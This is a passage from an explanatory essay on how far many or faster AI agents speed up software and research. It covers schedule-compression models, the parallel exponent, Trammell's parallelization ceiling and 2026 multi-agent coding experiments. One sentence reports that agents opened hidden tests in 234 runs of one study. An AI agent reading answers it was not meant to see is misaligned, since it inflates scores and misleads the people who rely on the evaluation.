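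Compressing a schedule may add more effort than the official multiplier allows for. Yang, Chen and colleagues report in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort* that the original COCOMO model added only 23 percent to the effort at the 75 percent level. They then calculated what multiplier would make the model match each project's actual effort. For the most compressed projects, the median was 1.94 in the 161-project database and 1.62 in a later one, compared with the official 1.43. Only 12 of the 161 projects had reported that much compression, and the reported ratings were unreliable. When Yang and colleagues calculated compression from the actual schedules, only 26 of the 161 ratings matched the reported ones.

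Other estimation tools set stricter limits. SEER-SEM, for example, treats any schedule shorter than its calculated optimum as impossible.

Lawrence Putnam, whose work QSM continues, proposed a much steeper exchange between time and effort. In his software equation,

S = C × K^(1/3) × t^(4/3)

S is the number of lines delivered, K is the total effort, t is the development time and C is a constant. For a program of fixed size, effort is inversely proportional to the fourth power of development time. Finishing in 75 percent of the time takes 3.2 times the effort, and finishing in half the time takes 16 times. Putnam and Thayer wrote that a substantial amount of data supported an exponent close to this. Putnam cited about 400 systems in support of the equation.

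That support looks weak. Derek Jones's blog post *Putnam's software equation debunked* (Shape of Code, 2024) traces the equation to a line fitted to nine projects and a loosely defined measure of difficulty. Jones could not find the pattern in 47 commercial projects studied by Ross Jeffery. In Jeffery's own analysis, productivity fell as total effort rose but hardly changed with development time. Jones also cites a 2014 paper by Han Suelmann, who reproduced Putnam's patterns from random data. COCOMO's milder penalties are a better guide to human teams, at least for schedules no shorter than 75 percent of normal.

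Applying either model to thousands of AI copies would go far beyond the data. It would also include the effort of training people, which the formulas do not separate from the effort of communication or integration. Speed is easier to adjust for. A team of 20 that did everything five times faster, including its tests and its dealings with the customer, would finish the 30-month project in six months.

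### When parallel work does pay

Extra workers can save a lot of time when nobody knows which approach will succeed. In the early 1940s, American officials supported five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb and carried four of them into production. Scherer notes that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Trying them one after another could have taken years longer.

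The economist Richard Nelson analysed this strategy for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He found the case for it clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very uncertain which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. According to a summary of the paper, the early stages also have to remove much of the uncertainty, because otherwise the prototypes give little help in choosing a design.

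Scherer retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With a probability of 40 percent it turns out to be a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise it needs another 50 months and $100 million. The expected time with one prototype is

20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months

and the expected cost is $90 million. With two prototypes, the chance that neither is good falls to 36 percent. The expected time drops to 50.8 months and the cost to $88 million, so the second prototype more than pays for itself. Ten prototypes would bring the time down to 40.2 months, at a cost of about $150 million. No number of prototypes can bring it below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of development after the prototype stage.

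Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper strategy. The Air Force could build one prototype at a time, up to three, and start another only if the last design was poor. That would cost $80.4 million on average but take 65.7 months. Trying designs in sequence saves money when an early one succeeds, and researchers can learn from each failure before the next attempt. Cheap AI labour would favour trying more designs at once, although the prototypes would still cost money.

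All these gains depend on the designs failing independently. If two AI copies drew on the same knowledge and always produced designs of the same quality, a project with a second prototype would still take 58 months and would cost $100 million instead of $90 million. Copies can exchange results quickly, which helps once their attempts differ. To make them differ, the owner may have to use several models or assign some copies to approaches they consider inferior. In December 1941, the favored methods for the bomb included separating uranium by centrifuge, but officials cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. A thousand copies of one expert who preferred the centrifuge would all have worked on it unless instructed to try something else.

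## How many extra copies are worth one faster worker?

Forecasters usually summarise the losses from waiting, communicating and duplicating work in one number, the parallel exponent, written λ (lambda). Multiplying the number of workers by N makes the work go N^λ times as fast. If λ is 1, twice as many workers finish in half the time. If λ is 0.5, halving the time takes four times as many workers, and if λ is 0, extra workers make no difference.

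Suppose that making every worker k times faster makes the whole project k times faster, which requires tests, tools and computers to keep up. Then N times the workers, each k times faster, give

speed-up = k × N^λ

and a k-fold gain in speed is worth as much as multiplying the workforce by k^(1/λ). The exchange rate changes a great deal over the values of λ that forecasters use:

| λ | Growth in workforce worth a doubling of speed | Growth in workforce worth a tenfold gain in speed | Speed-up from 50 times the workers | Speed-up from 1,000 times the workers |
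|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7× | 316× | 4.8× | 16× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 66× | 8.6× | 45× |
| 0.75 | 2.5× | 22× | 19× | 178× |
| 1 | 2× | 10× | 50× | 1,000× |

The owner of an AI workforce can use these figures to choose between many copies and fast ones. Under Steinhardt's rule, making every copy k² times faster divides the number of copies by k³. The exchange multiplies the speed of the project by

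k² × (1/k³)^λ = k^(2 − 3λ)

which is a gain only if λ is below two thirds. In Steinhardt's example, where k is 5, the project would go 3.6 times faster if λ is 0.4 and 1.8 times faster if it is 0.55, but a third slower if it is 0.75.

At current prices, the dividing line is a little lower. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fast modes charge twice as much per token and run up to 2.5 times as fast, so each copy costs up to five times as much per hour. At the full 2.5-fold speed, a fixed budget covers only a fifth as many copies, and these fewer, faster copies get more done when λ is below about 0.57.

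### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent comes from growth economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which technological progress depends on the number of researchers and on how much people have already discovered. A common form of it is

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. When λ is below 1, economists speak of "stepping on toes", because researchers who work at the same time may duplicate one another's results. The other exponent, β, stands for "fishing out": people tend to find the easy ideas first, so later improvements take more work.

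*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β. With those values, doubling the number of researchers makes technology grow 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to about a fifth of what it was.

An estimate of how many worker-years a project needs implicitly allows for fishing out, so a forecaster who has one needs only λ. But a value of λ for a whole economy may not suit a single project. Rival companies duplicate each other's research because they keep their results secret. A project with one owner avoids this duplication, which would raise its λ, but it has fewer different things for people to do at once, which would lower it.

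### Why growth statistics do not settle the value

Economists cannot separate λ from β when technology and the number of researchers have both grown at steady rates. For technology to keep growing at the same rate, S^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, so

growth rate of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of researchers normally grows by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.25 percent. Their exponents of 0.75 and 2.4 fit those rates, but so do 0.4 and 1.28, or 1 and 3.2, because the rates determine only the ratio between the exponents. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate this ratio from two growth rates. They list measuring the return to research away from steady growth as future work.

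These pairs of exponents fit past progress equally well but predict different effects from a sudden jump in the number of researchers. If that number rose a hundredfold overnight, progress would at first be 6 times faster with λ at 0.4, 32 times faster at 0.75 and 100 times faster at 1.

Automating research could cause a larger jump than that. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They put a researcher's daily work at about 500,000 tokens, which gives an AI workforce equal to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's. For a company with 5,000 human researchers, that would be a 4,000-fold increase. If nothing else held the work back, the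 increase would speed it up 28-fold with λ at 0.4, 96-fold at 0.55 and about 500-fold at 0.75.

The evidence on λ is thin. MacAskill and Moorhouse take 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, who also assumed it in their study of research productivity, and cite work by Jones and Williams as some evidence that λ is above 0.5. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent stepping on toes comes from a fall in researchers' average ability. The people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so a growing profession has to recruit less able people. With AI, the millionth copy is as able as the first. Removing half of the gap between λ and 1 would raise λ from 0.75 to about 0.88.

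For AI research, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. An exponent of 1.4 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which is hard to believe for people working in parallel. Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers who had published in each subfield, so they missed contributors from neighbouring fields. Some of the progress they attributed to researchers may also have come from computing power, which grew quickly over the same years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The ratio λ/β is also uncertain, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 and 90 percent intervals that together span 0.4 to 3.2.

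Even if that ratio were known exactly, λ would still affect the timing. Chan and colleagues consider a case where AI systems do all AI research and the AI workforce grows in proportion to the quality of its software. Ignoring limits on computing power and data, they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. If λ were 0.55 and β were lowered to keep the same ratio, their method would give about 40 months, because each doubling of software quality would shorten the next doubling by less.

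### One exponent for teams of every size?

Some forecasters use 0.4 for λ, which is near the bottom of the usual range and close to the 0.45 that COCOMO II implies for a compressed software schedule. This value gives believable results for a tenfold difference in headcount, where a company with 1,000 researchers would get as much done as 100 researchers working 2.5 times as fast. It looks wrong for a thousandfold difference, because the company would get only as much done as one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which means wasting more than 98 percent of its labour. At 0.2, a value that some people think the evidence may support, one researcher working four times as fast could replace the whole company.

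The exponent probably falls as a team grows. Suppose it is 0.8 between 1 and 10 researchers, 0.6 between 10 and 100, and 0.4 between 100 and 1,000. The company of 1,000 would then match one researcher working at 63 times normal speed, and its last tenfold expansion would have made it only 2.5 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, the exponent falls much more steeply. If 1 percent of the work must be done in sequence, the exponent for adding a few more workers is 0.91 in a team of 10, 0.50 in a team of 100 and 0.09 in a team of 1,000.

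It therefore makes sense to estimate the exponent for an increase from the workforce a project already has. For AI research, a middle guess is about 0.55, and 0.4 is also plausible, but nobody has measured it. The exponent could also be derived from a map of which discoveries depend on which others, though for research that hasn't happened yet, the shape of that map would be another guess. Faster workers would have a greater advantage over extra workers if the discoveries formed long chains than if many could be made in parallel.

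People who argue about λ may also mean different things by it. Some count only the loss from using many workers in place of one fast worker, while others also count the effect of a shortage of computers for experiments, which lowers λ. A λ that includes the shortage gives the wrong answer for how many copies are worth one faster worker, because the faster worker would have to wait for the same computers.

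### Trammell's ceiling

If the exponent λ is constant and above zero, a large enough workforce can finish a project in any length of time, however short. With λ at 0.75, a workforce 42 million times as large would finish a ten-year project in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible and that there is always a limit to how many workers research can use at once.

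He first distinguishes making goods from making discoveries. A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least double the output by doing the same thing twice. A second research team that repeats the first team's work produces another copy of the same blueprint, which is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

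Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once. Without one, adding engineers cannot remove the wait between rounds.

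Trammell gives the name "parallelization technology" to whatever lets people or AI systems divide, coordinate and recombine research. The simulator would count, and so do Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents. If P is the largest research workforce that the available parallelization technology can support, his proposal amounts to replacing S in the research equation:

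effective research input = the smaller of S and P

Suppose P is 100 times the present workforce and λ is 0.55 up to that ceiling. A hundredfold increase in workers would speed progress up 12.6 times. A millionfold increase would give the same speedup, because copies beyond the ceiling add nothing, so no number of them would be worth one faster worker.

P can rise over time. Trammell distinguishes three cases for AI research. In each, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers improve the software further.

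- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the ceiling never matters and the usual models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress, but the rate does not keep rising.

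Past growth rates are little help in choosing between these cases. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit, and data from periods when S was smaller than P contain almost no information about P. Chan and colleagues, citing his work, add that economists have tested the standard equation only against growth of a few percent a year.

Part of the ceiling comes from experiments. No company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and pick the best result. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers therefore have to choose experiments based on earlier ones, and each experiment is itself partly a series of computations that must run in order. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each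 experiment takes an advance such as faster chips.

Trammell makes a good case that a ceiling exists, but his argument is about very large workforces, and he doesn't estimate how large. If current methods could already coordinate a million copies on one project, the ceiling would not affect a forecast that assumed 100,000. He calls this an empirical question that researchers have barely studied.

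METR ran an experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly as spending rose. This is only weak evidence about λ or P, because a single agent that had used up its easy ideas would also slow down.

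To separate the two effects, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, and seeing how the results change with better coordination tools. Another test would use the record of past NanoGPT improvements to check whether each one works without the others. If so, separate workers could have found them all at the same time. Improvements that only work on top of earlier ones probably had to come in order.

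### Copies that coordinate well and think alike

The limit on how many workers can work together may be much higher for AI than for people, because copies can share their training, working notes and experiment logs. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could therefore bring a large one-time rise in this limit.

AI researchers could also try to improve their own coordination. A team that lost half its time to duplicated experiments would have a strong reason to build a better system for assigning them, and every later project could use it. But Trammell treats raising the ceiling as a research problem like any other, so work on it would face the same limits on parallel work. The one-time gain from identical copies is easier to count on than continued growth in P.

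Copies are easy to coordinate because they are alike, but this also makes them less useful as a group. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins. Today's copies have strongly correlated biases, and he considers their lack of variety a severe limitation.

Statistics gives a simple model of this. Suppose a company asks N copies to judge how promising a research direction is and averages their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as one taken from

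N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about 9 independent judges and a thousand are worth 9.9. No number of copies is worth more than 10. For this kind of work, similarity between copies acts as a ceiling and not just as a low exponent. It matters much less for running a thousand assigned tests, where the owner wants every copy to do the job in the same way.

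Developers may be able to make copies differ. Trammell expects further training, and systems that keep learning as they work, to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. But copies that had learned different things would have less in common, so they might be somewhat harder to coordinate than identical copies.

### A century of progress in a decade

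MacAskill and Moorhouse's best-known estimate depends on these assumptions. They argue that AI could bring about in less than ten years the technological progress that would usually take a hundred. They use the research equation to ask how much total research effort would have to grow for this to happen.

The workforce first has to make progress ten times faster, which takes an increase of 10^(1/λ). Ideas then become harder to find ten times as quickly as before, so research effort has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of the usual 4. Over a decade, with λ at 0.75, that comes to

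10^(1/0.75) × 1.4^10 = 21.5 × 28.9 ≈ 620

In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort, which makes it about ten million times as large. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress. The table gives the results of both calculations for other values of λ, with β adjusted each time to fit the same past growth. Its figures come from solving the equation in continuous time, starting with a workforce of the present size. For λ = 0.75 this gives about 280 years, slightly less than their figure.

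| λ | Growth in research effort needed for a century in a decade | Years of progress in a decade if effort grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9 million× | 58 |
| 0.4 | 9,100× | 175 |
| 0.55 | 1,900× | 235 |
| 0.75 | 620× | 280 |
| 1 | 290× | 310 |

Lowering the exponent from 0.75 to 0.4 raises the effort needed about fifteenfold but cuts the progress made in the decade by less than half, because effort that grows fivefold every year soon makes up for a low exponent. Among these values, only 0.2 gives less than a century of progress.

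A falling exponent reduces the gain from extra research effort far more. In a footnote that credits Trammell with the point, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of research effort. They set the exponent to 0.75 for today's workforce, and it falls as the workforce grows. Ten million times the effort then makes progress 13 times faster, compared with about 180,000 times faster if the exponent stayed at 0.75. Neither figure includes fishing out.

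They remark that 13 is still above the tenfold speed-up they need, but that the case is no longer clear, especially once they again allow for ideas becoming harder to find. The case is weaker than they suggest, because progress reaches 13 times its usual pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, progress averages about 7 times its usual pace over the ten years, which makes 70 years of progress, or 42 with a starting exponent of 0.4. In their aggressive scenario, where effort grows 25-fold a year, the logarithmic equation gives about 130 years of progress from a starting exponent of 0.75, still without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

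## How well do teams of AI agents divide large jobs?

In 2026, several research groups gave the same programming jobs to different numbers of AI agents. Two well-coordinated agents sometimes finished in half the time one agent took. Bigger teams usually got more done in a fixed period, but their output rose far less than in proportion to their size. In some experiments, extra agents made the work slower or worse.

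### From one agent to 1,024

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research tested the largest teams. Their paper, *Agensh*, describes how a system of the same name performed on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents receive a working program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The agents can run the original program but cannot read its code or use the internet, and hidden tests determine their score. Zhan and colleagues chose the five hardest programs, gave every team six hours and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for all the agents.

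On average, one agent passed 19.31 percent of the tests, 8 agents passed 20.68 percent, 32 passed 26.52 percent and 128 passed 28.78 percent. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the score rose from 33.89 percent with one agent to 50.94 percent with 128 and 55.06 percent with 1,024.

Unlike many systems, Agensh has no main agent that assigns work to the others, because a main agent can keep track of only so many workers. Every agent follows the same cycle. It reads the goal, the team's notes and its messages, picks a piece of work and posts a claim to it on a shared board. If two claims overlap, the agents settle it by direct message. The agent then writes its code, runs the original program and the new one on the same inputs, and keeps revising until the results are good enough. Next, it merges its code into the team's main copy. If the code conflicts with code another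 agent has since merged, the agent combines the two versions, checks the result again and retries the merge. It then posts a summary and looks for its next piece of work. Agents also post ideas that failed, so that others don't repeat them.

Larger teams divided labour in ways that nobody had prescribed. In the team of 128, agents picked reviewers with relevant experience, and in the team of 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' work.

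Zhan and colleagues started the agents gradually, one every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that. With this staggered start, the 1,024 agents worked about 4,800 hours in total during the six hours, and the 128 agents about 700. The larger team did about seven times as much work, and its pandoc score was 4 points higher.

### An exponent from one program

Scores after six hours don't show how much sooner a larger team would finish. For that, a forecaster needs the times that teams of different sizes took to reach the same score, and Zhan and colleagues give some for pandoc. At half-hourly checks, 128 agents first exceeded 30 percent of the tests at 30 minutes, 32 agents at 60 minutes and 8 agents at 90 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents took a third of the time, so

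16^λ = 3, and λ = ln 3 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 0.40

The evidence for this value is weak because it comes from one program and a low target, 30 percent, which even the single agent passed by the end. The features that agents rebuild first are probably the easiest to divide among agents, so the exponent is probably lower for the rest of the job.

The half-hourly checks also leave a wide margin of error in λ. The 8 agents passed 30 percent somewhere between 60 and 90 minutes, and the 128 agents within the first 30 minutes. λ would be 0.25 if the true times were 60 and 30 minutes, and 0.65 if they were 90 and 15.

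The estimate of 0.40 looks too low because the agents started gradually. Only about 60 of the 128 agents were running at the 30-minute check, and the average over that half hour was about 30. Counting 60 agents instead of 128 raises λ to 0.55, and counting 30 raises it to about 0.8. For the first 16 minutes, the teams of 32 and 128 had the same number of agents running, and by the 30-minute check the larger team had done only about a quarter more hours of work. Chance may have determined which team had passed 30 percent by then.

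The single agent stayed below 30 percent for the first two hours, so the team of 128 was at least four times as fast, which puts λ above 0.29. Agensh therefore makes very low exponents unlikely for this kind of work, but it cannot show which value in the range most forecasters use, 0.4 to 0.75, is right.

### Small teams against the clock

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, directly measured how long teams took to finish a job. Their system, DeLM, has a shared board, an idea Agensh took from it, and a queue of tasks that agents can claim. They tested DeLM on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, choosing tasks that took a single agent between 15 minutes and an hour. With GPT-6 Astra, two agents were 1.54 times as fast as one, and four were 2.05 times as fast. With Claude Opus 5.5, two were 2.02 times as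 fast and four were 2.49 times as fast.

These speed-ups imply exponents of 0.62 for Astra and 1.01 for Opus with two agents, and 0.52 and 0.66 with four. But the single agents worked without DeLM, so the gain from one agent to two combines the effect of a second agent with that of a better system. The step from two agents to four better shows the effect of adding agents. It made the work only 1.33 times faster with Astra and 1.23 times faster with Opus, which gives exponents of about 0.4 and 0.3. Accuracy also fell by 3 to 4 points, though it stayed above that of a single agent. Each agent in DeLM submits a complete solution, and in a team of four more of each solution comes from other agents, so one faulty part can spoil several solutions.

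How the agents coordinated mattered at least as much as how many there were. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a main agent can delegate work to subagents. On one task, the main agent spent 73 percent of its time waiting for them. Four DeLM agents spent 2 percent of their time waiting and finished the same task 5.5 times faster. When Mao and colleagues removed any one of DeLM's coordination mechanisms, two agents took about as long as one.

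Other systems saved little or no time. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) let an agent start up to 20 subagents, and it typically started 7 to 10. The tasks were 30 chosen at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, which gives agents only a written description of the software. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) put a manager in charge of several "engineers", each with a separate copy of the code. It used the Commit0-Lite benchmark, in which agents write Python libraries. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark but had the engineers share one copy of the code. Its system rejects an edit if another agent has changed any file that the edit relied on.

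| Experiment | Teams compared | Elapsed time | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, Opus 5.5 | 1 agent → 2 agents | 131 → 65 minutes | 82% → 93% | $20 → $18 |
| Lyu and colleagues, ProgramBench | 1 agent → agent with subagents | 39 → 40 minutes | 76% → 77% | $6 → $18 |
| Lyu and colleagues, NL2Repo | 1 agent → agent with subagents | 27 → 19 minutes | 68% → 71% | $3 → $12 |
| Geng and Neubig, Sonnet 4.5 | 1 agent → manager and 4 engineers | 12 → 26 minutes | 53% → 59% | $2 → $8 |
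| Liu and colleagues, 16 libraries in total | up to 2 engineers → up to 8 | 13 → 13 hours | 38% → 70% | $199 → $429 |

Subagents saved time on NL2Repo because its tests check each module separately, so a subagent's work counts as soon as it is ready. They didn't save time on ProgramBench because it tests the whole program, and the modules score nothing until the main agent has written the file that connects them. This file appeared after a median of 11.6 minutes with subagents, compared with 9.0 minutes for an agent working alone.

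In Geng and Neubig's system, the engineers worked at the same time, but their work entered the main copy one piece at a time, after tests. The pass rate rose when the team grew from two engineers to four, but fell at eight. Liu and colleagues, using a newer model, still saw improvement at eight. They also compared the two methods directly, with four engineers and the same model. The code passed 46.2 percent of tests when the engineers shared one copy and 24.6 percent when they worked in separate copies. The team size at which extra agents stop helping therefore depends on the coordination method, as we would expect from Trammell's argument about a ceiling.

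Better models may gain less from teams. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that subagents added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of the subagents' benefit had come from extra checking, and single agents running the newest model did more of that checking themselves.

Training for teamwork could have the opposite effect. The Chinese developer DeepSeek rewarded a model for delegating, communicating and finishing quickly. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), teams using it almost completely rebuilt 30.04 percent of a set of ProgramBench programs within eight hours, while single agents did so for 20.39 percent. With a one-hour limit, the difference was less than one percentage point.

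### Where extra agents did harm

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to keep improving their solutions to problems such as making a program run faster on a GPU. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. On two of them, the team of 100 also scored lower than the best of 100 agents that had never communicated. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on every task.

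Wang and colleagues point out that large groups tend to converge on one solution, while separate teams give the owner several different attempts to choose from. Choosing is easy only when a program can score each attempt, as it could here.

In the same experiments, doubling one agent's working time on a machine-learning task from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a second agent for the same 6 hours raised the average by 5.4 points. An agent running at double speed would do 12 hours of work in 6, so on this task a second agent helped more than doubling the speed would have, and λ was above 1.

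Dividing a job too finely can make it fail. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded messages and file use in 1,902 runs of small Python tasks, with up to 16 agents. One task was a chain of eight calculations. Teams of two and four agents got it right in nine runs out of ten, and teams of eight failed all ten. The instructions said to pass on an unrounded tax figure in the seventh step and to round everything at the end in the eighth. An agent that wrote both steps could reconcile them. In the teams of eight, a different agent wrote each step, and although the agents discussed rounding in every run, they never agreed on it. Giving each agent one step does not always cause failure. Teams of 16 passed all 20 runs of a sixteen-step chain when they could choose how to coordinate.

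The number of messages at first grew roughly with the square of team size, as Brooks's count of pairs implies. In one task where each agent held part of a specification, two agents sent 6.1 messages per run, four sent 28.5 and eight sent 71.3. Most of the growth came from introductions early in the run, and it stopped in the largest teams. On the sixteen-step chain, teams of 8 and 16 both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly wrote to everyone at once.

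Naming one agent as coordinator did not reliably help. Making agents communicate through shared files cut the text they produced by about 42 percent in teams of eight on the task with the divided specification, but increased it by about 10 percent on the main chained task.

Some of the success rates may be too high, because agents opened the hidden tests in 234 runs. Destefanis and Aste repeated the key comparisons of coordinators and file use where agents could not open the real tests, and got the same results. They did not repeat the eight-step chain, but access to the answers is unlikely to explain why teams failed it.

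Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight, but the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew. Tokens per agent can fall simply because more agents share the job, so this result does not show that eight is the best size. This part of the study did not measure the time taken or the quality of the result.

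Wu and colleagues separately timed a structured team, with a coordinator and specialists, on five tasks. The team averaged 214.5 seconds, compared with 159.7 for Claude Code, and completed slightly more of the required features (85.7 percent against 82.0). One task caused most of the delay. On the other four, the team averaged 152 seconds and Claude Code averaged 143.

Faster teams can also produce worse code. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), Claude Code's agent teams were the fastest of the existing methods on one benchmark but passed 16.3 percent of the tests, compared with 20.1 percent when agents did the work in sequence. A method that gave closely connected files to the same agent took 45 to 52 percent less time than sequential work and passed more tests. But if nearly every file depends on every other, this method puts them all in one group and nothing runs in parallel.

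### Two completed projects

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. But the programs it produces are inefficient, and it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

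For an average program of that length, COCOMO II gives 30 months, about 65 times as long as the agents took. This comparison makes the agents look better than it should, because they had extensive test suites and could compare their work with GCC's, which most new software projects cannot do. Carlini also noticed that AI-written code often duplicates existing functions, which adds to the number of lines.

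The agents spent only part of the two weeks writing. If all 16 ran throughout, each averaged about 7 tokens a second, slightly less than Steinhardt's rate for human thought and far below the speed at which current models write. Reading code, compiling and running tests presumably took up much of the remaining time.

The agents claimed tasks by creating small files listing what they were working on, so that others could avoid the same tasks. This was enough while there were many separate failing tests. When compiling the Linux kernel, though, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that different agents met different bugs. Most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and the rest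 of the agents' environment. The two weeks may not include all of that preparation, since Carlini had already used the project to test earlier Claude models.

The other project, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), was research that produced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a way to halve its effective key size. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. One agent had dismissed the central idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. Anthropic does not give the number of agents, so the project provides no estimate of λ.

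The agents took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Getting to that result took a week, during which a researcher worked with the agents, mostly managing the project. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, at least five weeks after the work began.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but experts did not spend all of that time looking for an attack, so the ratio of two years to 60 hours, almost 300, is a poor measure of the speed-up. Anthropic's second result, an attack on a weakened version of the AES encryption standard, allows a better comparison between discovery and checking. Claude found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

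## How much of the time saved on tasks reaches the finished product?

Even if Claude had found its attack on the weakened AES instantly, the result would have been ready only a week sooner, because people would still have had to check it. Companies that use AI for everyday work have the same problem. Some tasks become much faster, but the companies can't finish the product until the other tasks are done.

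Suppose a software team takes 20 working days to deliver a new feature. It spends 2 days deciding what to build, 8 writing the code, 4 reviewing it, 4 testing it and 2 fitting it into the rest of the product. An AI system that makes coding eight times faster cuts those 8 days to 1, so the feature takes 13 days. Delivery is only about 1.5 times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts.

Even that gain can disappear if reviewers fall behind. If reviewers can read only 10 changes a week and the writers go from submitting 10 to submitting 20, the team still delivers 10 a week and the queue grows by 10 a week. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and that staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. AI can help with some of the reviewing. Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates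 that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai.

People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic says this work would not have happened without AI, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

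### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains at each stage of software production. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code, and distinguished three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents do a whole task and return a finished change.

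Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who never did. They used the second developer's output from exactly one year earlier, when that developer was less likely to be secretly using AI. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, a pull request asks the project to accept a finished piece of work, and a release is a packaged version for users.

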